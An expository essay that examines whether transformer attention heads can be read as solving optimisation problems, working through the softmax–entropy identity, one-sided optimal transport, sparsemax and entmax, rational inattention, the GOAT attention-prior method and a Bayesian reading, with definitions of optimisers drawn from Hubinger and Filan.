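# Whether trained components can be read as solutions to optimisation problems they were never trained to solve

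## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Engineers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until it gives high probability to the tokens that do come next. The network contains many small components called attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Engineers set no goal for any single head. Yet *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) shows that a head's weights are the exact solution to the problem of favouring the tokens most similar to the current one while keeping the weights as evenly spread (as high in entropy) as possible.

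Researchers have made claims of the same form about image denoisers, image classifiers and whole stacks of layers, and new ones keep appearing. For instance, *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) defines a "free energy" for attention using the same two ingredients, similarity and entropy. What can we learn about a network from such a fact? It might reveal something that training built. It might follow from a formula that the engineers wrote down before training, in which case an untrained network would have the property too. Or it might be a redescription that could be given of any function.

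The training objective is the quantity that training explicitly minimises. An optimality reading is the claim that a component's output, updates or behaviour solves a specified optimisation problem. An unstated problem is one that appears in such a reading but not in the training objective.

### Training by gradient descent

Language models are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, present as a measure of the difference between the model's probabilities and those of real text. The loss on a real text is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

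Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and ℓ(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little, so the training program moves every parameter the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the full gradient would require a pass through all the data, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch of text and use a fresh batch for each step.

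The loss depends only on the network's final probabilities. Training adjusts each parameter in a head only according to its effect on those probabilities, which is calculated with the chain rule. The loss has no term for the similarity between tokens or the entropy of a head's weighting.

### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that current language models build on, and with it the standard form of the attention head. Each token enters the head as a vector, a list of numbers. The head multiplies that vector by three matrices of learned parameters to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It then compares the current token's query with each available token's key by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.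 The resulting score is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

With q for the query, and kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value of token j, the rest of the computation is two lines:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / τ) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ / τ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The first line, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, each proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature τ. The second line averages the values with those weights. A lower temperature concentrates the average on the best match. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Vaswani and colleagues set τ to the square root of the key's length, which was 8 for their keys of 64 numbers, because they suspected that large raw scores would make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. In the part of the network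 that generates text, they also set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives those tokens zero weight and so prevents the model from using them.

The model built by Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, and they remarked that individual heads clearly learned different tasks. All eight use the same two lines, but they differ in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, which gradient descent adjusts. So a property that follows from the two lines alone holds for every head, whatever task the head has learned.

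### Readings of outputs, of updates and of behaviour

Optimality readings come in three kinds, and they need different evidence.

A reading of outputs treats the input as defining a problem and the output as its solution. In Litman's result, for example, a query and a set of keys define an objective over possible weightings, and the attention weights are its unique minimiser. Changing the query changes both the problem and its solution. Cotterell and colleagues call their version of this result a variational characterisation, using the usual term for a description of an object as the minimiser or maximiser of some quantity. Some readings, called "normative", add that the problem is the one the component ought to solve, for instance because its solution is the best estimate available from noisy data. Anyone proposing a normative reading must also show that the assumptions behind the "ought"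 fit the component's actual situation.

A reading of updates treats each layer as one step of an algorithm that lowers an energy function, which computes a single number from the network's internal state. *YuriiFormer* (2026) reads a transformer's attention layers as gradient-based updates of an "interaction energy" between tokens, and the layers between them, which process each token separately, as updates of a "potential energy". Such a reading can be true even if the network never reaches a minimum, but the steps must have the claimed form. If the reading also claims descent, the energy must fall from layer to layer.

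Reading a system's behaviour means looking only at its choices in various situations, not at its internals, and asking whether those choices would maximise some utility function. Economists have long defended explanations of this type with the phrase "as if". The corresponding term in AI safety is "behavioural objective". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines it informally as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring rewards from actions, would recover.

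### Being a solution and being a solver

Moving from "the output solves this problem" to "the component is solving this problem" requires a separate argument. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition concerns internal structure, so input-output behaviour cannot settle whether a system meets it. Their example is a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in the bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching beforehand.

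The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it largely to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against the proposal that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. He added a second case to answer the reply that a bottle cap is too simple to count. A liver is complicated, and its owner's bank balance would be far lower without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance. His follow-up, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, constructs optimisers whose goals would have been achieved at least as well without them. It adapts these cases from thought experiments about moral responsibility, in which a standby arrangement would have secured the same result anyway. Greatly raising a quantity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for searching internally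 for ways to raise it.

An attention head is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it does not generate alternative weightings and compare them. It takes dot products, exponentiates, divides and averages, once. The attention weights solve a problem about similarity and entropy in roughly the way a bottle cap solves the problem of keeping water in, except that the weights are provably an exact solution.

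Reading a component's updates as optimisation steps would, if correct, come closer to describing a solver. Filan counts gradient ascent as an optimisation algorithm because one can see that each iteration improves the objective a little. A stack of layers that lowered an energy step by step would pass the same informal test, even if it stored no explicit copy of the energy.

The definition has a vague boundary, though a single softmax is not a borderline case. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned, as one alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for behaviour that pursues a coherent objective. Filan, reviewing his own post later,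 knew of no definition that would let someone inspect a mechanism and determine whether it is an optimiser. One commenter had gone further and argued that a mechanism is an optimiser only to an observer who does not understand it. Filan replied that he could understand a standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options down to the physical level and it would still seem to him an optimisation algorithm. This is a good reply, and it suits neural networks, because every arithmetical step in them can be inspected.

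### Some problem always exists

There is a cheaper way to arrive at an optimality reading, and it works for everything. Let f be any function from inputs to vectors. Then for every input x,

f(x) = the y that minimises ½‖y − f(x)‖²

The squared distance is zero when y equals f(x) and positive otherwise, so f(x) is the only minimiser. Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019), in *Deep Declarative Networks*, state this as a formal proposition about differentiable network layers. They use it to show that ordinary layers fit their framework, which defines a layer by the problem its output solves, regardless of how that problem is solved. They add that there is no reason to rewrite a layer this way in practice. The argument for the minimum holds for any f, including a trained head, an untrained head, a head with a programming error and a table of random numbers.

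Readings of behaviour can also be trivial. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system, even a brick, maximises the objective that equals 1 if the system does what it does and 0 otherwise. Readings of updates have much the same problem. If no internal state occurs at two different depths, each state determines how many layers remain, and that number is an "energy" that falls at every step.

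Showing that a function solves some optimisation problem is therefore never informative in itself. Banning objectives that contain the function's own output does not exclude the trivial cases, even for an average. Gould and colleagues note that the mean of a list of numbers is the value u that minimises the sum of ½(u − xᵢ)². The mean does not appear in this objective, but for n numbers with mean m the sum equals (n/2)(u − m)² plus a constant that does not depend on u, which is the trivial objective again. The first form is still useful because it makes it easier to see how the problem could be changed. Replacing the square with the absolute distance, for example, moves the solution for the list 1, 2, 9 from the mean, 4, to the median, 2. Gould and colleagues use substitutions of this kind to design averaging layers that are less sensitive to outliers.

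Philosophers met the same difficulty in asking when a physical system implements an algorithm. In what are now called triviality arguments, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that far too many systems would count as implementing an algorithm if all it took was some mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer that the mapping must also preserve the effects of interventions, so that changing part of the system has the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm. This still leaves open which mappings to allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complicated mappings allow any neural network to match any algorithm, which makes the unrestricted notion "trivial and uninformative". A match can be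 informative if only a narrow class of mappings is allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers found no match with the hypothesised algorithm when they treated groups of individual neurons as its variables, but they found one after rotating the network's internal coordinates.

An optimality reading needs a restriction of the same sort, on the problems it may invoke. One candidate, which Cotterell and colleagues set out for functions that turn scores into weights, is that the weights p must maximise

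p·s − Ω(p)

where s is the list of scores and Ω is a regulariser, a penalty on some weightings, which stays the same for all scores. This form excludes some functions. If p and p′ are the solutions for score lists s and s′, each must do at least as well as the other on its own list, and adding the two inequalities gives (p − p′)·(s − s′) ≥ 0. Roughly, weights must move with the scores. A function that applied softmax to the negated scores, and so gave the most weight to the worst match, would violate the inequality, and no choice of Ω could rescue it. Membership of this class is therefore a fact about a function that could have been otherwise.

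The class of problems has to be restricted before anyone looks at the component. An analyst who can widen the class after each failure will eventually find a problem that any given function solves, so success will reflect the analyst's persistence rather than a property of the component.

### Three questions for every case

For some readings the identity is a theorem with no exceptions, for others it holds only in a simplified network, and for others it is an approximation whose error has to be measured. Litman's theorem is exact for every finite query and set of keys, provided that the strength of the entropy term equals the temperature.

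An interpretation of a trained component might also hold if the network's parameters were random. The reason for checking this comes partly from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that the standard analysis of the day reported brain activity predictive of emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects equivalent cases in AI. In its demonstration, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy from the internal activations of BERT, an older language model, even though the network's parameters were random. The paper recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with randomised parameters and using the result as the baseline.

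The comparison with a random network works a little differently for a theorem. An identity can hold in both the trained and the random network without anyone having made a statistical error, and the comparison then shows where the property comes from. Litman's proof assumes nothing about how the queries and keys arose, so his identity already holds for a head at the start of training and cannot be evidence of anything the head learned.

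One test of an optimisation reading is whether it predicts anything that the formula alone does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges explanations by whether they support prediction and manipulation and hold up under intervention, and Geiger and colleagues likewise tie computational explanation to generalisation and prediction. This test is especially hard for exact readings. The softmax formula, for example, already fixes the attention weights for every set of scores, so an equivalent description cannot predict different ones. Any new prediction must be about something the formula leaves open, such as which scores training will produce, or how the network will perform after an engineer swaps the entropy term for another penalty.

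## Softmax attention weights as the solution of an entropy problem

The proof that softmax weights solve an optimisation problem takes only a few lines. Write sⱼ for the score of token j, and let p be any list of non-negative weights that sum to one. The entropy of p is

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

It is zero when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n tokens share the weight equally. The problem is to find the p that maximises

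F(p) = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ + τ H(p)

The first term is the expected score, the average of the scores under the weights p. Maximising it alone would put all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The second term rewards spreading the weight out, and the temperature τ sets the size of the reward.

A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the requirement that the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative of F(p) − λ(Σⱼ pⱼ − 1) with respect to each pⱼ to zero gives

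sⱼ − τ(log pⱼ + 1) − λ = 0

So log pⱼ equals sⱼ/τ plus a constant that is the same for every token, and pⱼ is therefore proportional to exp(sⱼ/τ). Dividing by the total gives the softmax. The non-negativity constraint needs no separate treatment, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of weight to a token that has none always increases the objective. Entropy is strictly concave (its graph curves downwards in every direction), so there is only one maximum.

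For the same three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the softmax weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The expected score is 1.575 and the entropy is 0.832, for a total of about 2.41. Equal weights have more entropy (1.099) but an expected score of only 1, for a total of 2.10. Putting all the weight on the first token gives an expected score of 2 and no entropy, for a total of 2.00.

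The amounts by which the two alternatives fall short, 0.31 and 0.41, have a simple meaning. Write a for the softmax weights. Since sⱼ = τ log aⱼ + τ log Σₗ exp(sₗ/τ), substitution gives

F(p) = τ log Σₗ exp(sₗ/τ) − τ KL(p‖a)

Here KL(p‖a) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/aⱼ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from a that is zero only when they are equal. This proves the theorem again without calculus. It also shows that the entropy objective is a constant minus the divergence of p from the softmax output, just as the sum of squares minimised by a mean is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from that mean. In both cases, the expanded form is useful because its parts can be changed.

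All of this mathematics was already known. Cotterell and colleagues trace the softmax to Ludwig Boltzmann's 1868 work in statistical mechanics, and Litman calls its link with maximum entropy a classic result. His contribution is to describe the problem as a form of optimal transport and to draw conclusions about training from that description.

### What "one-sided" leaves out

Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. For example, suppose each bakery in a city has a fixed supply of bread, each café has a fixed demand, and each route has a cost per loaf. A valid plan must use up every supply and meet every demand exactly. The entropic version adds a reward for spreading deliveries over many routes, which guarantees a unique solution and makes it easier to compute.

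In Litman's version, the query is a source with one unit of attention to distribute, the keys are the destinations, and the cost of a route is the negative of its score. Litman describes the problem as a degenerate case of transport and calls it "one-sided" because the amount each key receives is not fixed in advance, while noting that the term is not standard.

Dropping the demands makes each source's allocation independent of the others. Suppose two queries both give scores of 2 and 0 to the same two keys. At temperature 1, softmax puts 0.88 of each query's weight on the first key. If each key had to receive exactly one unit in total, the entropic solution would split each query's weight evenly between the keys. Some attention layers impose constraints of this kind, and they usually need an iterative algorithm that alternately rescales the rows and columns of the weight matrix. Softmax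 needs no iteration because it can handle each query separately. Litman's appendix poses a single problem for the whole matrix of queries and keys, but that problem separates into one per query.

With only one query, adding demands would determine the weights, and the scores would have no effect. Describing attention as transport is therefore accurate but adds little, because attention lacks the demand constraint that distinguishes transport from ordinary entropy maximisation.

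### Changing the penalty

Softmax belongs to the class of rules that maximise p·s − Ω(p), with Ω equal to minus the temperature times the entropy. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a rule that amounts to using half the squared norm, ½Σⱼ pⱼ², instead. Completing the square shows that the solution is the list of weights nearest to the list of scores in ordinary Euclidean distance. It has the form

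pⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − t)

where the threshold t takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 the threshold is 1 and the weights are exactly 1, 0 and 0. Closer scores share the weight: 1, 0.5 and 0 give 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Weights can reach zero because the slope of the squared penalty, unlike that of entropy, stays finite there.

Softmax and sparsemax both belong to a family of rules called entmax. Litman writes the family's penalty as Σⱼ(pⱼ^α − pⱼ)/(α(α − 1)). Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and letting α approach 1 gives softmax at temperature 1.

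| Rule | Penalty Ω(p) | Weights for scores 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | (4/3) Σ (pⱼ^1.5 − pⱼ) | 0.831, 0.169, 0 |
| Sparsemax | ½ Σ pⱼ² | 1, 0, 0 |

Each rule is optimal only by its own standard, and the theorems do not determine which standard a network should use. Putting all the weight on the first token came last of the three options under the entropy objective, but it comes first under the squared penalty, scoring 1.50 against 1.32 for the softmax weights and 0.83 for equal weights.

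Martins and Astudillo compared the two rules in a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) with an attention mechanism. The network classified sentence pairs from a collection of 570,000 by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy on the test set was 82.20% with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention. On the development set softmax was slightly ahead, by 82.86% to 82.52%. Adding attention therefore affected accuracy much more than the choice of penalty did. Sparsemax selected only a few words in each sentence, which made its selections easier to interpret.

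### One solution, many problems

The entropy theorem holds even for untrained heads and for heads trained to make the model's predictions worse. Trained heads can still concentrate their attention despite the entropy term, because training can push the scores far apart and drive the entropy towards zero.

Litman proves that the entropy problem has a unique solution, but this does not rule out other problems with the same solution. An analyst who sees only the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for scores of 2, 1 and 0 cannot tell which penalty produced them. A squared penalty with an added linear term, ½Σⱼ pⱼ² − b·p with b = (−1.335, −0.755, 0.090), gives the same weights for those scores. If the scores change to 0, 1 and 2, however, softmax reverses its weights, while the modified squared penalty puts all the weight on the third token.

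If the objective must have the form p·s − Ω(p), the weights for every possible list of scores determine Ω for all positive weights, up to a constant. Let V(s) be the objective's highest value for scores s. If one score rises slightly, V rises at a rate equal to that token's weight, because the weights were already optimal and so the change in them has no first-order effect. The weights therefore determine every slope of V, and so V itself up to a constant. For softmax, V must be τ log Σₗ exp(sₗ/τ) plus a constant, a function that Litman also derives. Every list of positive weights is the softmax of some scores, and for those scores Ω(p) = p·s − V(s). For all positive weights, Ω(p) is therefore −τH(p) plus a constant.

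This identifiability result is real, but it depends on the assumed form of the objective. For example, a shopper might divide a budget of 1 among several goods to maximise Σⱼ wⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share spent on good j and wⱼ measures the shopper's taste for it. The best share for each good is wⱼ divided by the sum of the tastes. If wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ), these shares are the softmax weights, although the objective contains no entropy term and no expected score. The head computes exponentials and divides by their sum, which gives no reason to prefer the entropy problem to the shopper's as a description of it.

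Even within the assumed form, the scores and the temperature are not separately meaningful, because doubling both leaves the weights unchanged. Litman reads the usual temperature, the square root of the number of entries in the key, as a sensible strength for the entropy term. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot products have a variance equal to the number of entries, and dividing by the square root brings the variance back to 1. But that independence is an assumption about random vectors, and training can rescale the queries and keys by any amount. Doubling a head's queries has the same effect on its weights as halving its temperature.

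The scores also need not measure similarity in the usual sense. Queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so a token need not score highly with itself, and a head that links closing brackets to opening ones must give high scores to unlike tokens. The score depends on the key's length as well as its direction. If any dot product counts as a similarity, then saying that a head favours similar tokens means only that it favours tokens with high scores.

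To claim that a head ought to use softmax weights, one needs a task on which to judge them. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study a simplified regression problem in which the answer depends on a single token whose position is hidden. A variant they call Bayes-softmax achieves the best possible predictions on this problem, so the optimal rule for a task need not be ordinary softmax.

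### Backpropagation as a policy gradient

In his second main theorem, Litman proves that during training, backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients with the chain rule, changes a head's scores according to each token's "advantage". He describes this as a "sophisticated and rational Optimal Control strategy". The term "advantage" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and a policy gives each available action a probability. An action's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward, and a policy gradient shifts the probabilities to raise the expected reward.

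The theorem follows from the way softmax weights respond to the scores:

∂aₖ/∂sⱼ = aₖ(δₖⱼ − aⱼ)/τ

where δₖⱼ is 1 if k and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Let uⱼ = −∂ℓ/∂aⱼ be the rate at which the loss would fall if token j received more weight. The chain rule then gives the direction in which gradient descent moves each score:

−∂ℓ/∂sⱼ = Σₖ uₖ ∂aₖ/∂sⱼ = (aⱼ/τ)(uⱼ − ū), where ū = Σₖ aₖuₖ

In the running example, suppose only the third token is useful, so u is 0, 0 and 1. The average ū is then 0.090. Gradient descent pushes the third score up in proportion to 0.082, and the first and second scores down in proportion to 0.060 and 0.022.

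The identity is correct. The same expression is the exact gradient of expected reward for a softmax policy whose actions earn fixed rewards uⱼ. But Litman also calls the update "variance-reduced", which does not apply to attention. A reinforcement learner usually tries one action at a time and estimates the gradient from the rewards it receives. Subtracting an average from those rewards makes the estimate less noisy. An attention head takes a weighted average of all the values, so it has no sampling noise to reduce. The average appears in the formula because the weights must sum to one, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight of the others. Unlike the policy's fixed rewards, uⱼ in attention also generally changes as the weights change.

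The proof does not use the transport problem. Martins and Astudillo had already written the softmax derivative as a value minus a weighted average in 2016. They had also found a similar form for sparsemax, which uses an unweighted average over the tokens with non-zero weight. As a result, if sparsemax gives one token all the weight and small changes in the scores would not alter this, the gradient on every score is zero, however useful another token might be.

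The optimisation reading makes one modest contribution here by explaining both formulas together. Suppose the penalty is a sum of separate terms ω(pⱼ). For tokens with positive weight, the condition for a maximum is sⱼ − ω′(pⱼ) = λ. Differentiating this condition shows that a small change in the scores changes each of these weights by (dsⱼ − dλ)/ω″(pⱼ). Since the weights must sum to one, dλ is an average of the score changes, weighted by 1/ω″. The curvature of the penalty therefore determines the average, with 1/ω″ equal to pⱼ/τ for the entropy penalty and 1 for the squared penalty. Any smooth penalty of this kind should give an advantage-like formula, so the formula is not evidence that softmax learns in an especially rational way.

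Litman also infers from the Fisher information matrix that ordinary backpropagation is "manifold-aware", meaning that it takes account of the geometry of the space of distributions. The Fisher matrix measures how much a probability distribution changes when its parameters do, and for softmax it is the table of derivatives above divided by τ. But natural gradient descent, the method designed to take account of this geometry, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, while backpropagation in effect multiplies u by the matrix itself. Litman states this difference and calls the two updates dual. In practice, backpropagation barely changes the score of a useful token that has almost no weight, whereas the natural gradient does not shrink the update because the weight is small.

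A token's score need not measure its usefulness to the model, uⱼ. That usefulness depends on the loss and the token's value vector, neither of which enters the score. If training could adjust each score separately, it would stop once every token with positive weight was equally useful at the margin, since each uⱼ would then equal ū. The scores could still differ, for example 2, 1 and 0. The head would still maximise expected score plus entropy, as every softmax does, but its scores would no longer track any difference in marginal usefulness.

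### Comparison with a rationally inattentive decision-maker

Economists use the theory of rational inattention to model people who could make better choices by learning more, but for whom learning takes effort. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) argues that attention weights solve a problem of this type. It suggests that this might explain evidence that language models show the same kind of bounded rationality as people.

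In the standard model, the world is in some state ω, and the decision-maker chooses an action a with utility u(a, ω). Information costs κ per unit, where the quantity of information is the mutual information between state and action, a measure of how closely choices depend on the state. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that optimal choices follow a modified logit rule:

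P(a|ω) = P(a) exp(u(a, ω)/κ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b, ω)/κ)

The factor P(a) is the marginal probability of choosing a, averaged across states. It must be self-consistent, meaning that averaging the probabilities on the left over all states gives the P(a) on the right. It represents how strongly the decision-maker leans towards an action before learning anything about the state.

The softmax formula omits the marginal P(a) that appears in this logit rule, although Nguyen and Zhu state that the two have the same functional form. Under the logit rule, the odds of a over b are exp((u(a, ω) − u(b, ω))/κ) multiplied by P(a)/P(b). Under softmax, with scores as utilities and κ as the temperature, the odds are the exponential factor alone. The two rules therefore agree only when all the available actions have the same marginal probability.

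This can make a large difference. Suppose a commuter chooses between a train and a bus. On half of all days the train is worth 2 and the bus 0, and on the other half the train is worth 0 and the bus 1. With κ = 1, a commuter following softmax would take the train on 88% of days of the first kind and 27% of days of the second. The rationally inattentive commuter takes it on 95% and 48%. The self-consistent marginal probability of taking the train is 71%, because the train is better on average and checking the timetable takes effort.

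The two rules differ because they come from different objectives. Nguyen and Zhu call entropy the information cost, but mutual information is the entropy of the marginal minus the average entropy of the choices within each state. The rational-inattention objective therefore has a term that the softmax problem lacks, −κ times the entropy of the marginal. A commuter who takes the train every day without checking anything uses no information and incurs no penalty. A head that puts all its weight on the first token for every query also uses no information about the query, but its entropy bonus is zero.

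If a token's utility is defined as its score minus τ times the logarithm of its average weight, the logit rule reproduces the head's weights exactly. But this repair to the comparison is available for any rule with positive weights, since setting u(a, ω) = κ log(P(a|ω)/P(a)) makes the rule optimal. Rational inattention can therefore rule out such a rule only if something other than the choices restricts the utilities. It is also unclear what the average weight would mean, since the available tokens change from one text to the next, while the commuter's options stay the same.

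Nguyen and Zhu call the maximum of the entropy objective a head's "bounded rationality value" and its highest score the "full rationality value". In the running example these are 2.41 and 2. The gap of 0.41 is the negative log of the largest weight, 0.665, so it contains no information beyond that weight. A head that put all its weight on one token would therefore count as fully rational even if the token were useless.

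The proposed explanation of human-like behaviour is weak for a related reason. A language model's choices depend on what its many heads and layers have learned, but the softmax formula is the same in an untrained model that outputs nonsense. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, also take inspiration from attention when they model language-model agents as rationally inattentive, but they test the agents' choices with revealed-preference methods, which provide no evidence about the agents' attention heads.

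### Designing attention from an objective

Even if all these criticisms are right, the entropy problem could still be useful for inventing new kinds of attention. Martins and Astudillo, for example, defined sparsemax by an optimisation problem and then derived its formula. Litman shows that the same approach recovers ALiBi, an existing method that subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the token's distance. He adds a term to the objective that penalises attention to distant tokens.

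He also replaces the entropy term with a penalty for departing from a chosen "prior" distribution π over the tokens. Maximising p·s − τ KL(p‖π) gives

pⱼ = πⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₗ πₗ exp(sₗ/τ)

When the prior π is uniform, this is the ordinary softmax, because the penalty then differs from −τH(p) only by a constant. The formula has the same form as the rational-inattention rule, but the designer can choose any π, even one that doesn't match the head's average behaviour.

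*You Need Better Attention Priors* (Litman and Guo, 2026) turns this formula into a method called GOAT, in which each head learns its own prior. The logarithm of the prior is added to the scores and has two parts. The first depends on the distance between two tokens and is a sum of sine and cosine waves with fixed frequencies and learned strengths. The second depends only on the position of the key and gives the head a separate way to create an attention sink, a token (often the first) that attracts a lot of weight whatever the query is. In an ordinary head, such a token needs a key that scores highly with nearly every query. GOAT reserves a few entries of each query and key for the prior, so that existing, unmodified fast attention software can run it.

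The paper's largest test compared two language models of 1.23 billion parameters, one with GOAT and one with RoPE, a common method that encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. Both were otherwise trained with the same settings, on texts of 2,048 tokens. The results below are perplexities, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Length of test text (tokens, rounded) | Perplexity with RoPE | Perplexity with GOAT |
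|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.82 | 20.75 |
| 4,000 | 28.53 | 21.04 |
| 8,000 | 89.45 | 22.69 |
| 16,000 | 417.43 | 24.77 |

GOAT and RoPE perform almost equally at the training length. On longer texts, RoPE's performance collapses while GOAT's gets only slightly worse, though RoPE without any adjustment for longer texts is a weak baseline. In a smaller test with 125 million parameters, Litman and Guo also included ALiBi. It too remained stable on long texts, but its perplexity at the training length was 1.55 points higher than GOAT's.

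In small models, the number of waves mattered mainly for long texts. Going from one wave to eight lowered perplexity from 35.49 to 35.18 at 2,000 tokens and from 38.28 to 35.15 at 8,000. GOAT also helped, more modestly, on a test of spatial questions about images whose patches were given in an unfamiliar order. It answered 20.3% correctly, against 16.5% for RoPE and 17.2% for a model with no position information.

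These experiments are good evidence for the design, but they do not test whether attention heads solve transport problems. In an appendix, Litman and Guo acknowledge that a log-prior is algebraically the same as an additive positional encoding, a position-dependent number added to each score. Earlier transformers learned such numbers without any transport theory, usually as a table with one entry for each distance or range of distances. GOAT's distinctive feature is the sum of waves, which can be computed for any distance. According to another appendix, this form follows from three engineering requirements rather than from the transport problem. The prior must fit inside a dot product of fixed size, depend only on relative position, and stay bounded at long distances.

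Their account of attention sinks follows more directly from the objective. If a head's scores all lie within a range r (after division by the temperature), each token's weight must lie between exp(−r) and exp(r) times its prior weight πⱼ. When the query does little to distinguish the tokens, r is small and the weights move close to the prior. In the trained 125-million-parameter model, the learned prior had a sharp peak at the first token, and the weight on that token fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the scores became more spread out. The move towards the prior follows from the formula and would occur with any prior. Training produced the peak, although the design made it easy to learn by including an optional adjustment specifically for the first token.

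## Attention output as a Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian reading accounts for both a head's weights and its output, the weighted average of the value vectors, whereas the entropy problem accounts only for the weights. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) sets out assumptions under which the weights are the probabilities of competing hypotheses and the output is the best estimate of an unknown quantity. The core of the construction comes from Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan (2021).

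Suppose the current token needs information from an unknown source J, which is one of the available tokens. Token j has prior probability πⱼ of being the source. The query is a noisy observation of the source's key, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to each entry. The information itself, which Chedid calls the payload, is a random vector Y with mean vⱼ if token j is the source.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to that observation. With Gaussian noise, the second factor shrinks with the squared distance between query and key:

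P(J = j | q) ∝ πⱼ exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The squared distance expands to ‖q‖² − 2q·kⱼ + ‖kⱼ‖². The term ‖q‖² is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, leaving

P(J = j | q) ∝ πⱼ exp(−‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ²) exp(q·kⱼ / σ²)

If σ² equals the temperature τ, the last factor is the numerator of the softmax. The weights are then exact posterior probabilities if the other two factors cancel, which they do when all the keys have the same length and the prior is uniform. If the lengths differ, the prior must be proportional to exp(‖kⱼ‖² / 2τ), which gives longer keys a higher prior probability.

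Given the query, the average payload is the sum over tokens of vⱼ times the probability aⱼ that token j is the source. This sum, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, is the posterior mean, and it is what the head computes. This result also assumes that, once the source is known, the query carries no further information about the average payload.

### How much the prior has to do

The running example shows the prior's effect when the keys are the single numbers 2, 1 and 0, the query is 1, and the noise variance and temperature are both 1. The scores are again 2, 1 and 0. The query matches the middle key, so with equal priors the middle token would be the most probable source, with probability 0.45 against 0.27 for each of the others. But softmax gives the middle token 0.245 and the first token 0.665. To reproduce the softmax weights, the priors must be 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. In a head with keys of 64 numbers, for which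 τ is 8, a key of length 12 would need a prior probability 148 times that of a key of length 8.

Nothing in the head's computation favours this prior. Doubling every query and halving every key would leave all the scores and weights unchanged. In the example, however, the query would become 2 and the keys 1, 0.5 and 0. The first key would then be the nearest, and the required prior would change to 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26. The same weights are therefore compatible with different combinations of prior and observation.

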